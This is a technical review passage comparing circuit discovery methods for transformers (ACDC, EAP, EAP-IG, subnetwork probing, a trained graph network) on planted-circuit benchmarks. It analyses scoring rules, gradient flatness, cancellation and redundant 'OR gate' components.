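For a circuit with one edge, the AUROC is the share of edges outside the circuit that rank below the planted edge. A model with two layers and four heads per layer has 54 edges, if each head counts as one node. A method scores 1 if it ranks the planted edge first, 0.98 if it ranks it second and 0.91 if it ranks it sixth. About half of the models have one-edge circuits, and on these the comparison measures how many wrong edges rank above the right one. That is little evidence of whether a method can recover a mechanism with several steps.

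Case 33, which checks whether a token has an odd or even number of letters, appears to be one of these models. ACDC's loss there may be due to a single edge that it dropped at too low a threshold. Gupta and colleagues left the cause to future work.

### The 2026 rerun

In the current version of their study, Tan and colleagues ran the five methods themselves, on a test set with less repetition. They treated two models as related if, for example, their programs differed only in names and constants, or if their planted circuits were the same. The test set contains one model from each of 16 unrelated groups. Fifteen come from InterpBench, and they trained the other from a TracrBench program. The median planted circuit contains 5.7% of the edges.

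| Method | AUROC, median | AUROC, mean | Average precision, mean | Precision at planted size, median | Recall at planted size, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.956 | 0.581 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.615 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Edge SP | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.509 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Node SP | 0.848 | 0.819 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

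The AUROC columns use every available threshold. ACDC and EAP-IG score almost the same. EAP's median is only slightly lower than theirs, but its mean is much lower than its median, so it must have done badly on a few models.

Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the planted edges, so planted edges at the very top of a method's ranking raise it most. Methods X and Y from the toy model both had an AUROC of 0.875, but their average precision differs. X ranked the planted edges 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 12th, which gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/12) / 4 = 0.83. Y ranked them 2nd, 4th, 5th and 7th, which gives 0.54.

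By this measure, EAP-IG overtakes ACDC, and edge SP moves slightly ahead of EAP. All the scores are far above the score expected from random guessing, which roughly equals the share of edges that belong to the planted circuit.

For the last two columns, Tan and colleagues let each method return no more edges than the planted circuit contains. This is a generous test, since someone who studies an unknown circuit doesn't know its size. Even so, the best median recall was 0.586, which means every method typically missed at least four in ten planted edges. ACDC had the highest precision, at 0.708, partly because it often returned fewer edges than the limit. If the planted circuit had ten edges, ACDC would return about eight, and five or six of them would be right.

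Nobody could reliably reconstruct an algorithm from such a result, because each of these circuits contains several errors, and one wrong or missing edge can change which component seems to do what. A median AUROC of 0.979 suggests much better recovery, but AUROC can easily be high when planted edges are rare.

A user could accept a larger circuit in order to miss less. Tan and colleagues also measured the median recall at fixed sizes:

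| Share of all edges returned | ACDC | EAP-IG | EAP | Edge SP | Node SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.096 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.458 | 0.388 |
| 5% | 0.762 | 0.929 | 0.718 | 0.745 | 0.522 |
| 10% | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.950 | 0.786 |
| 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

EAP-IG typically finds the whole planted circuit within the top 10% of edges, but its median precision there is 0.289, so about 70% of the edges it returns are wrong. At 20%, every method has a median recall of 1, and the highest median precision is 0.220. The methods therefore usually find the planted edges, but they also return several times as many edges that don't belong.

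### The scoring rule changes the order

ACDC has the highest AUROC only when the curve uses all thresholds. Tan and colleagues' main evaluation follows the MIB benchmark for language models and draws each curve from circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. With these curves, ACDC no longer ranks first. Its median, like EAP's, is slightly below the 0.946 of a graph neural network that Tan and colleagues trained for the task. Edge SP is roughly level with that network, although it was 0.09 behind when the curves used all thresholds.

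Neither rule treats the methods quite equally. EAP and EAP-IG score every edge separately, so when all thresholds are used, their curves have one point for each distinct score. The curves for ACDC and SP have at most 16 points, one for each setting that Tan and colleagues tried, plus the two ends of the curve. As on the Tracr models, the gaps between points may explain part of SP's low scores, and they make ACDC's first place more impressive.

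Fixed sizes solve this problem, but the smallest ones are too small for many of the models, which have only about a hundred edges even with separate query, key and value inputs. In these models, 0.5% of the edges is less than one edge. At sizes up to 0.5%, the median precision and recall are zero for every method except node SP. Several of the ten points therefore give almost no information about the top of the ranking, where the methods differ most.

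ACDC can also return only the circuits that its own runs produce, which probably explains its recall of 0.096 at 2%. If one run gives a circuit with 1% of the edges and the next gives one with 4%, ACDC has no circuit close to 2%, whereas EAP-IG can take the first 2% of the edges in its list.

Tan and colleagues prefer fixed sizes because every method then gets the same ten tests. That is reasonable, but someone who wants to know which method ranks edges best would prefer a score over all thresholds, and someone who wants a usable circuit should look at precision and recall. The top methods differ so little that none of these scores alone can show whether ACDC or EAP-IG is better.

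### Why did EAP rise from last place?

In the 2024 study, EAP did worse than edge SP on every model. In the 2026 study, EAP's mean AUROC was 0.05 higher than edge SP's, and its median was 0.105 higher. The two studies differed in several ways, and we can't tell from the results how much each difference mattered.

The most obvious possible explanation is that the models differ. By choosing only one model from each group, Tan and colleagues removed most of the repeated single-component circuits. If EAP fails on that kind of circuit, it would have failed about eight times in 2024 and perhaps once or twice in 2026. The gradients may also differ. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models and suspected that training them to 100% on both intervention tests was the cause. They trained the later InterpBench models with a revised procedure and accepted slightly lower scores, so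 the gradients EAP uses may have been larger in those models.

Another possible explanation is the sign of the scores. In the toy model, the planted edge H1 → H3 had an EAP score of −6. Syed and colleagues rank edges by absolute value, which puts this edge near the top, but ranking by raw value would put it at the very bottom. Using a loss instead of a lead reverses the signs, so useful edges should mostly have positive scores, but a poor gradient estimate can still have the wrong sign. If an edge's true effect is +4 and EAP estimates −3, ranking by absolute value still makes the edge look important, while ranking by raw value makes it look like one of the least important edges in the model.

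Gupta and colleagues describe EAP as removing the edges whose scores fall below a threshold. If they applied the threshold to raw scores, some planted edges may have ranked last only because their scores were negative. Taking absolute values is not always better, because if many edges outside the circuit have large negative scores, they move up the list too.

Results could also depend on how researchers turn scores into a circuit. They can keep the k highest-scoring edges or use Hanna and colleagues' rule, which builds the circuit backwards from the output. Suppose the planted circuit is Input → M1 → Output, and EAP gives a high score to Input → M1 but a low one to M1 → Output. The first rule adds Input → M1 early. The backward rule can't add it until M1 → Output is in the circuit, and by then it may have added many wrong edges. On another model, the backward rule might help by excluding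 high-scoring edges that have no path to the output within the circuit.

A difference in software is a less likely explanation, at least for EAP-IG, because both studies used the implementation in Miller and colleagues' library. That version differs from Hanna and colleagues' original, so the results may not apply to the original.

EAP is fast, so researchers could directly test which change raised its ranking. They could run it on both sets of models, with raw and absolute scores and with both selection rules, which would take eight runs per measure.

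EAP's rank relative to subnetwork probing (SP) remains unresolved. Even within the 2026 study, EAP is ahead of edge SP on AUROC but slightly behind it on average precision. Three other results are better supported because they appear in both studies despite the change of models: ACDC and EAP-IG are close to each other, EAP-IG recovers circuits better than EAP, and node SP is behind ACDC. Edge SP's position is less clear. It was close to the leaders in 2024. In the 2026 rerun, it was well behind them when the curves used all thresholds, but it nearly matched ACDC on behaviour-based scores.

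### Learning from known circuits

The five methods start from scratch on every model. Planted circuits make another approach possible, in which a neural network learns from solved examples what circuit edges look like. Tan and colleagues call this graph circuit learning. It works in five steps:

1. Run the transformer on an original and a corrupted input, and calculate the gradient on the original one.
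2. Describe each edge by six vectors. Two of them hold what the source component computes on each input, and two hold what arrives at the target. The last two are the gradient at the target and the same gradient translated back to the source.
3. Convert these vectors to a common length, because different transformers use different dimensions.
4. Pass information between related edges with a graph neural network. In the version that did best in cross-validation, two edges can exchange information if one leads into the component that the other leaves.
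5. Average over token positions and inputs, and give each edge a probability of belonging to the circuit.

Training adjusts the network's weights to bring these probabilities closer to the planted circuit. Planted edges count for more when they are the minority, because the network could otherwise score well by rejecting every edge. Tan and colleagues trained it on 25 models from seven groups, and their checks found none related to the 16 test models.

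They also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. For each transformer, it trains a small network to choose edges that preserve the transformer's output. Like subnetwork probing, it does not need any known circuits, but it calculates its masks from the transformer's weights instead of learning each mask separately.

| Method | AUROC, median | Average precision, mean | Precision at planted size, median | Recall at planted size, median |
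|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph circuit learning | 0.945 | 0.489 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| The same without connections between edges | 0.858 | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.553 | 0.500 | 0.487 |

With all thresholds, the trained network has a lower median AUROC than ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP. The network and EAP use essentially the same information (activations on two inputs and a gradient on one of them), but EAP combines it with a fixed formula, while the network has to learn how to combine it. The network's mean AUROC is slightly higher than EAP's (0.914 against 0.896) and its average precision is almost the same, but EAP finds more of the planted edges when the recovered circuit is limited to the size of the planted one. So training on known circuits has not yet brought a clear gain over EAP, which needs no training.

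Without the connections between edges, the network has to evaluate each edge separately, and it does worse on every measure (second row of the table). This is some evidence for Tan and colleagues' argument that an edge's importance can depend on the edges around it. The size of the effect again depends on the scoring rule. With ten fixed sizes, removing the connections lowers the median AUROC only from 0.946 to 0.926.

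Results also vary a lot with the network's design. Tan and colleagues tried many combinations of architecture, connections and training labels, and chose among them by cross-validation on the 25 training models. One design scored 0.931 in cross-validation but only 0.816 on the test models, while another scored 0.913 in cross-validation and 0.962 on the test models. Seven groups of related models are probably too few to choose a design reliably.

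The first version of the study, for example, reported a median of 0.902 for the best of 14 designs, but Tan and colleagues had picked that design after seeing the test results. The design with the best cross-validation score reached 0.876. In the current version, they use cross-validation to choose the design.

Once trained, the network needs about as many passes through a new transformer as EAP does, plus its own calculation, without ACDC's long series of ablations. But it can only learn the kinds of circuit that researchers have managed to plant. Most of its training examples are small models that each carry out a single algorithm, and Tan and colleagues have not yet tested it on an ordinary language model.

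## Why do methods that rely on gradients misplace edges?

EAP and EAP-IG both use gradients to estimate the effect of an ablation, but EAP-IG recovered planted circuits better in both comparisons on InterpBench. A gradient describes the response to a very small change, while an ablation usually makes a large one. The two methods differ mainly in where they take the gradient. EAP takes it only at the original input, where a confident model may hardly respond to small changes.

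### A loss that is flat at the original input

Take a model that chooses between two answers. Let m be its margin, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss is then

L = log(1 + e^(−m)),

and its slope is −1 / (1 + e^m).

Suppose m is 10 on the original input, and ablating an edge lowers it by 15, to −5. The model now gives the wrong answer, and the loss rises from 0.00005 to 5.0. EAP multiplies the change in margin by the slope of the loss at m = 10, which is −0.000045. It therefore estimates an increase of −15 × −0.000045, or about 0.0007, but the actual increase is more than 7,000 times larger.

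At m = −5, the slope is close to −1. If the margin changes steadily as the edge moves from its original to its corrupted value, the average slope is −0.334. Multiplying that by the change in margin, −15, gives the true rise of 5.0.

With only a few points, the estimate depends on where they lie. The five points that Hanna and colleagues use include the original input but not the corrupted one. The formula in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does the reverse, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) puts each point in the middle of its step.

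| Gradient taken at | Margins | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original input only (EAP) | 10 | 0.0007 |
| Five points, including the original input | −2, 1, 4, 7, 10 | 3.5 |
| Five points, including the corrupted input | −5, −2, 1, 4, 7 | 6.5 |
| Five midpoints | −3.5, −0.5, 2.5, 5.5, 8.5 | 5.0 |

The midpoint version takes no extra computation. Its error shrinks with the square of the number of points, while the error of the other two shrinks only linearly. Still, a 30% error is small compared with EAP's.

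Using the margin as the measure would also fix this example, because the margin's slope is the same everywhere. KL divergence from the model's own output would not help EAP, because its gradient at the original input is zero. EAP-IG takes most of its gradients at other points, and its five midpoints again give 5.0. *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts KL divergence as an advantage for EAP-IG, since faithfulness tests typically use it too.

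### Do tiny gradients explain EAP's low scores?

Gupta and colleagues suggested that EAP and SP did worse than ACDC because training to perfect scores had left the InterpBench models with very small gradients. But EAP only ranks edges, and shrinking every gradient by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. In the example, EAP gives an edge that lowers the margin by 15 a score of 0.0007, which is far too low, but still correctly ranks it above an edge that lowers the margin by 1, which scores 0.00005.

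This explanation requires some scores to shrink more than others or change sign. One possible cause is that a model is more confident on some inputs than on others. Suppose 99 of 100 inputs have a margin of 10, and ablating a planted edge lowers the margin by 15 on each of those 99. On the last input the margin is 2, and ablating an edge outside the circuit lowers it by 1. The slope is about 2,600 times steeper at a margin of 2 than at a margin of 10. Averaged over all the inputs, EAP gives the planted edge 0.0007 and the outside edge 0.0012, while their true effects are 5.0 and 0.002.

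Scores can also cancel across inputs. Suppose ablating an edge lowers the margin by 15 on half of the inputs and raises it by 15 on the other half. The loss rises by about 5 on the first half. On the second half, it can't fall by more than 0.00005, because it is already almost zero. The true average effect is therefore about 2.5, but EAP's estimates for the two halves are +0.0007 and −0.0007, which average to zero.

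*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the standard workflow as averaging each edge's scores over the dataset before ranking the edges. Positive and negative scores can cancel in that average, and taking absolute values afterward does not undo the cancellation. The paper proposes grouping inputs with similar score patterns and searching for a circuit in each group. This should help when the groups separate inputs on which an edge acts in opposite directions.

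The problem is different on the two numerical InterpBench tasks, where Gupta and colleagues used EAP with the mean absolute error, whose slope does not shrink as the model improves. The slope is 1 if the output is slightly too high and −1 if it is slightly too low, so in a nearly perfect model the sign of EAP's score depends on a negligible error. Suppose the correct output is 0.5, the model gives 0.501, and an ablation lowers this to 0.201. EAP predicts that the error will fall by 0.3, but it rises from 0.001 to 0.299. If the model had given 0.499 and the ablation had lowered it by the same amount, EAP would have correctly predicted a rise of 0.3.

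Numerical noise is a less likely cause. Computers store small and large numbers with about the same relative precision, so a tiny gradient is unreliable mainly when it is the difference between much larger numbers.

Some evidence counts against the simple version of Gupta and colleagues' explanation. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC on the same models, so gradients away from the original input must have been informative. In the 2026 rerun by Tan and colleagues, plain EAP had a higher AUROC than both versions of SP, although almost all the models came from InterpBench. Perfect accuracy also does not imply tiny gradients, since a margin of 0.1 on every input would give 100% accuracy with a slope of almost −0.5.

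Rerunning EAP on the 2024 models with the margin as the measure would test this directly. It would remove the shrinkage at the output, so any remaining errors would have to come from inside the model.

### Flat spots and cancellation inside the model

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studied such internal errors in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It compared the rankings from attribution patching, which applies EAP's estimate to nodes, with the effects of real ablations. Attribution patching missed many important nodes, especially the queries and keys of attention heads.

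Methods that rely on gradients misplace edges because the softmax that turns attention scores into weights is nearly flat when a head strongly prefers one token. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and scores one of them 8 points higher, so that this token gets 99.97% of the attention. Ablating the query reverses the difference, and the token's share falls to 0.03%. But the slope of the softmax at the original input is only 0.0003 per point, so a gradient method estimates that the 16-point change lowers the share by about half a percentage point instead of nearly 100.

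Kramár and colleagues' correction recalculates the attention weights with the replaced query or key and uses gradients only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

Compiled models should be an extreme case. The last head of tracr-reverse attends to a single token, and Tracr multiplies its attention scores by 100, so almost no gradient reaches the components that compute which position to read. EAP should miss the edges between those components even under zero ablation, where those edges matter.

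Kramár and colleagues also found that gradient-based estimates can miss a node when its effects oppose each other. Suppose ablating a node lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" by 10 through its direct connection to the output, and raises it by 9.5 through a later layer. The true effect is −0.5. If the gradient overestimates the effect through the later layer by 5%, the total estimate is −0.025, 20 times too small. Scoring edges instead of nodes doesn't fully solve this, because an edge's target can also affect the output by two opposing routes, and the gradient at the target's input adds them up.

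Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, takes the absolute value of each estimate, and averages the results with a small correction. Blocking the later layer in the example changes the estimate to −10. In a 12-layer model, the node's final score would be 0.93, which is hard to overlook. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, though reusing intermediate results can almost halve the added computation.

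In a test on one factual prompt in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention nodes came from the softmax correction. GradDrop recovered three neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits the cancellation account. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They recommend the softmax correction alone for attention nodes on a whole dataset.

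They also recommend actually ablating the top-ranked nodes, which exposes any that don't belong. Missing nodes are harder to catch, so they ablate random subsets of the remaining nodes and calculate a statistical upper limit on the effect of any they have overlooked.

They expect their corrections to help with edges too, but they tested them only on nodes, and neither comparison on InterpBench included the corrections. For models that small, one could skip the approximation and ablate each edge separately. The median test graph in Tan and colleagues' study has 262 edges, so this would take only 262 forward passes over the data.

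### Would a different path help?

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that EAP-IG still has a milder form of EAP's problem. For one edge in the IOI task, they found that the gradient was nearly zero in the first and last fifths of EAP-IG's path. Their method instead builds its path step by step, each time changing the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to the corrupted output. On six tasks in GPT-2 models, it improved faithfulness by up to 17.7% over earlier gradient methods.

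Flat stretches should add almost nothing to the score, though, because the loss barely changes there. In the worked example, the loss is nearly flat over 40% of the path, and five midpoints still give the right answer.

The new path also loses the guarantee that makes averaging accurate. EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the two activations, even though the path may bend. If all the path's points lay where the slope is close to −1, the score in the example would be almost 15, three times the true effect. The circuits may still be better, because a ranking does not require accurate values. In the course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) point to an extreme case in the study by Syed and colleagues. EAP's scores there did not correlate with the effects of real ablations, yet its circuits matched hand-traced ones better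 than ACDC's did.

To see how much faithfulness the approximation loses, Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from the measured effect of ablating each edge. These circuits were sometimes more faithful than EAP-IG's, so better estimates could still help on some tasks. But even exact scores would only measure the effect of each edge separately.

### How the penalty can close the wrong mask

SP also uses gradients, but it takes them while its masks partly ablate the model, so a flat loss at the original input matters less. Small gradients can still do harm, because training closes more masks if the gradients of the task loss shrink while the penalty for open masks stays the same.

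A flat loss also encourages half-open masks. Suppose the edge from the worked example has a mask z, so that the margin is −5 + 15z, and the penalty is simplified to 3z. The loss and penalty add up to 3.0 if the edge is kept (z = 1) and 5.0 if it is removed (z = 0), so the method should keep it. But training settles at z = 0.43, where the sum is only 1.5 (a loss of 0.2 and a penalty of 1.3). Rounding the mask to the nearest whole number then removes the edge, and the loss rises to 5.0.

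In this example, the same mistake occurs at any penalty between about 1.1z and 5.0z. Real SP often draws masks that are exactly 0 or 1, which makes such compromises less favorable but does not rule them out.

Training length is another arbitrary choice. Gupta and colleagues trained SP for 3,000 epochs, so we can't tell from their scores whether some masks were still changing when training ended.

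Edge SP's results also depend on the random seed. Across five seeds, Tan and colleagues' mean AUROC for edge SP had a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.002 for ACDC and almost zero for EAP and EAP-IG. Each mean covers 16 models, so if the seed affects each model independently, the standard deviation for a single model is typically about four times as large, or 0.056. A user who runs edge SP once on one model could therefore get a noticeably better or worse circuit by luck. But edge SP's mean AUROC over all the models and seeds is 0.109 below ACDC's, which is too large a gap to be due to luck.

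Training can even produce a circuit where none should exist. Conmy and colleagues ran the methods on networks whose query, key and value weights they had shuffled, which should have left the networks unable to do the task. Atkinson and Prakash point out that SP and HISP still found circuits with a low loss, while ACDC did not. For SP, this suggests that training the masks can create a working circuit from parts that did not perform the task before.

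### How node SP gets its edges

Node SP has an additional handicap: as with HISP, an edge counts as found whenever the method keeps both of its ends. With k kept nodes, that can bring in up to k(k − 1)/2 edges. If the planted circuit is a simple chain, only k − 1 of them are right, even when SP has selected exactly the right nodes:

| Nodes in the chain | Planted edges | Edges counted as found | Precision |
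|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 19 | 190 | 0.10 |

The effect on AUROC is smaller. Suppose the chain of five nodes is in a model with 54 edges. If SP chooses the nodes perfectly, it includes all four planted edges and 6 of the 50 others, so the false positive rate is 0.12. Connecting this point to the two ends of the ROC curve with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.94. This may be why node SP and edge SP had almost the same median AUROC in the 2026 rerun, while node SP's average precision was much lower.

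The rule can also overstate how well node SP finds edges. If SP keeps two nodes for unrelated reasons, the rule counts a planted edge between them as found, without any evidence that one node reads the other's output.

Tan and colleagues' fixed circuit sizes are also confusing, because for node SP they are a share of the node masks, not of the edges. At the smallest sizes, node SP therefore returned more edges than the other methods could, which is why only its median scores were above zero. Its lead at those sizes is not evidence of a better ranking.

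## Why do methods miss components that back each other up?

Better gradient estimates can't fix every error, because the exact effect of an ablation can be misleading too. If a model has two components for the same job, removing either one seems harmless. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* demonstrates this on a hand-built transformer with two attention heads and an MLP. Each head writes 1, and the MLP computes

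f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b),

where a and b are the heads' outputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This is the same as min(a + b, 1), the sum of the two outputs capped at 1. The MLP works as an OR gate, because one active head is enough for an output of 1.

The correct circuit contains both heads, but none of the three methods recovered it, even though the test used zero ablation. ACDC kept one head. HISP kept neither head but included the input, which the circuit doesn't need. SP kept one head and several unnecessary nodes, some of which Conmy and colleagues could not explain.

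### What decides which head survives

ACDC's result follows from two tests:

1. Remove the first head. The output is min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, as before, so the head stays out.
2. Remove the second head as well. The output falls to 0, so this head goes back in.

The head that ACDC tests second therefore survives. In its usual order, that is the lower-numbered one.

With trained masks, the result can instead depend on the starting values. Suppose there are no random draws, the output is min(z₁ + z₂, 1), and the masks start at 0.9 and 0.7. At first, lowering the masks a little doesn't change the output, so the penalty lowers both at the same rate until they reach 0.6 and 0.4. Lowering them further would reduce the output, so training stops there if the penalty is small enough. Rounding then keeps the first head and removes the second. If both masks had started at 0.8, they would have stopped at 0.5,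 and a cut-off slightly above 0.5 would have removed both heads. Real SP draws its masks at random, which makes such ties less stable.

### Where an OR gate responds

Conmy and colleagues report only which components survived. The table adds calculated scores for their OR gate and two alternatives: an AND gate, max(a + b − 1, 0), and a plain sum, a + b. In all three cases, a and b are both 1 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one. Each score is an absolute value for a single component, a or b.

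| | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with no input active | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one input active | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both active | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Effect of ablating one of two active inputs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of restoring one input when neither is active | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient score at the original input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An ordinary ablation turns off only one of an OR gate's two active inputs. The other input keeps the gate's output on, so the ablation shows no effect. The gradient at the original input is zero for the same reason.

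Integrated gradients also cover the earlier part of the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The OR gate's output rises with a slope of 1 in each input until both inputs reach 0.5, then stays flat. Each input's score is the average slope, 0.5. The AND gate is flat first and rises later, which gives the same average. With the five points that Hanna and colleagues use for EAP-IG, the scores would be 0.4 for OR and 0.6 for AND. EAP-IG can therefore give credit to both heads of an OR gate, which neither EAP nor ACDC can do here.

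### Noising and denoising

Another remedy, suggested by the table's row on restoring an input, is to start from the corrupted run and put original values back in. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this denoising, and calls the usual resample ablation noising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse.

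Denoising alone would be a poor replacement, because it can also miss earlier steps in a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron brings back the answer because its stored value already reflects both words, but restoring the head alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing.

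Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned the argument into a general account of circuit discovery. They look at one receiver node and the sender nodes that feed it. The senders form an AND gate if the receiver needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each makes its own contribution. They hold that any circuit is a combination of these gates. Two results follow from the definitions:

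- Noising can recover complete AND and ADDER gates, but not complete OR gates. Denoising can recover complete OR and ADDER gates, but not complete AND gates.
- The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs only one edge from each OR gate, plus all edges of the other gates. The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness needs only one edge from each AND gate, plus all the others.

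Here, a circuit is complete if removing it from the model makes the behaviour disappear. A circuit with only one head of the OR gate is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because the other head still produces the right output without it.

Chen and colleagues checked the first result on a one-layer model like the one above. With noising, ACDC and Edge Pruning found one input of the OR gate and EAP found none. All three found both inputs of the AND and ADDER gates. With denoising, the AND and OR results swapped.

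### Combining the two directions

Their remedy is to use both directions at once, in a slightly different way for each method:

- ACDC adds the increase in KL divergence from noising to the one from denoising, and compares the sum with its threshold.
- EAP adds the gradient on the corrupted input to the gradient on the original one.
- Edge Pruning trains one set of masks for each direction and averages them.

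As written, the version for EAP ranks edges exactly as does a simple variant from Hanna and colleagues that averages the gradients on the two inputs. In the table's units, it gives each input of an OR or AND gate a score of 1 and each input of an ADDER gate a score of 2. A small circuit would therefore include ADDER edges before OR or AND edges.

Chen and colleagues also label the edges by comparing the two directions. An edge is labelled AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The labels make sense only if the two circuits are about the same size. If noising returned 200 edges and denoising returned 100, at least 100 edges would be labelled AND, regardless of their function. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. Mislabelling was acceptably low when the sizes were about equal, so they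 used equal sizes throughout.

They then tested the combined method on three tasks in GPT-2 Small, including IOI, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the difference was largest for EAP. The combined circuits were clearly more faithful than the noising circuits for EAP, and about as faithful for ACDC and Edge Pruning. These results fit the theory, since EAP is the only one of the three methods that should miss both inputs of an OR gate.

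The combined method also gave more consistent circuits. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted how many edges differed between pairs of them. On the IOI task, the count fell by these amounts when they switched from noising to the combined method:

| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
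| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the randomness to OR gates, and say it grows with circuit size because larger circuits contain more of them. But relative to circuit size, the improvement rises only from 8% to 10% for Edge Pruning and falls from 3.4% to 2.5% for ACDC. There is also a simpler explanation for Edge Pruning, since averaging two separately trained sets of masks should reduce randomness whether or not the model contains OR gates.

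Another check is partly circular. When Chen and colleagues removed a single OR edge, the output barely changed. But an edge is labeled OR partly because noising it had too little effect to put it in the noising circuit, so a small change in output was almost guaranteed.

Better evidence comes from the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads in the IOI circuit. In the circuits that ACDC found, the senders of an OR gate nearly always had the same role, as one would expect of substitutes, while the senders of an AND gate usually had different roles. For example, the heads that copy the right name needed input from two kinds of earlier head.

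### Partial backups and varied prompts

Real components rarely form such clean gates. Suppose each head in the OR example writes 0.7 instead of 1. With both heads the output is still capped at 1, but removing one lowers it to 0.7. ACDC now keeps both heads if its threshold for an acceptable drop in output is 0.1, but only one if the threshold is 0.5. EAP still misses both, because the gradient of the output is zero at the original input. The same pair of heads can look like an OR gate or an ADDER gate, depending on the threshold.

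Backup in language models usually seems to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of what the model had lost, leaving an effect large enough to notice. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) also expects most components with the same effect to add up, so that each makes a measurable difference. At the time, he knew of no confirmed case in a large language model of several components being active together when each was fully sufficient.

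Whether a method misses these components also depends on the prompts. Conmy and colleagues used a single prompt, on which both heads write 1. If each head instead wrote 1 on half of the prompts, independently of the other, only the first head would be active on a quarter of them, and removing it would change the output there from 1 to 0. The same would hold for the second head on another quarter. ACDC would then find both heads, unless its threshold were very high. An OR in a program therefore causes the failure only if its two inputs carry the same information on nearly all the prompts, which is why Mueller recommends more varied data.

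### Backups that are silent until needed

The argument for denoising assumes that both senders of an OR gate are active on the original input, but some backups aren't. Suppose a backup head writes 0 while the main head works, and 1 if the main head fails. Noising the backup changes nothing, since its output doesn't matter while the main head works. Denoising it changes nothing either, because the value it restores from the original run is 0, so the combined method also misses this head.

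Ablation may not activate such a backup. If the backup reads the main head's output, removing the whole main head activates it. But ablating only the edge from the main head to the model's output leaves the backup's input unchanged, so the backup stays inactive. An edge-based method would then correctly find the main head but give no sign that a backup exists.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that this problem affects a whole class of scores. If a score uses only a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model, it can't always distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant component. Their solution is to remove the main components first:

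score of u = (effect of ablating u after removing S) − (effect of ablating u with S in place),

where S is the set of main components and u is any other head. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, S consists of three heads that copy the right name to the output. Removing them lowers the lead of the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads take over.

Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores pick out those eight among the other 141 heads. Their own score had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation and 0.581 for EAP-IG. This result was specific to removing the main heads, since the AUROC fell to 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The test favours their method somewhat, because researchers originally identified the backups in a similar way. The user must also know S beforehand, so the method can complete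 a circuit but not find one from scratch.

Backups don't always exist. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check on circuits for the concept of animacy. The researchers removed the circuit that EAP-IG had found, ran EAP-IG again on the remaining edges, and found no strong, compact backup circuit. There could still be a backup spread over many edges.

### Why one score per edge is not enough

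Tan and colleagues criticise scoring edges separately by using the interaction between two ablations, which is their joint effect minus their two separate effects. This interaction differs between the three cases, being −1 − 0 − 0 = −1 for the OR gate, −1 + 1 + 1 = +1 for the AND gate, and zero for the sum.

Their second-derivative approximation does not help with these gates. At the original input, each gate's output is locally flat or linear, so the second derivatives are zero even though the interaction is not. Tan and colleagues note that the approximation fails at the kinks of a ReLU, but that the definition itself still works.

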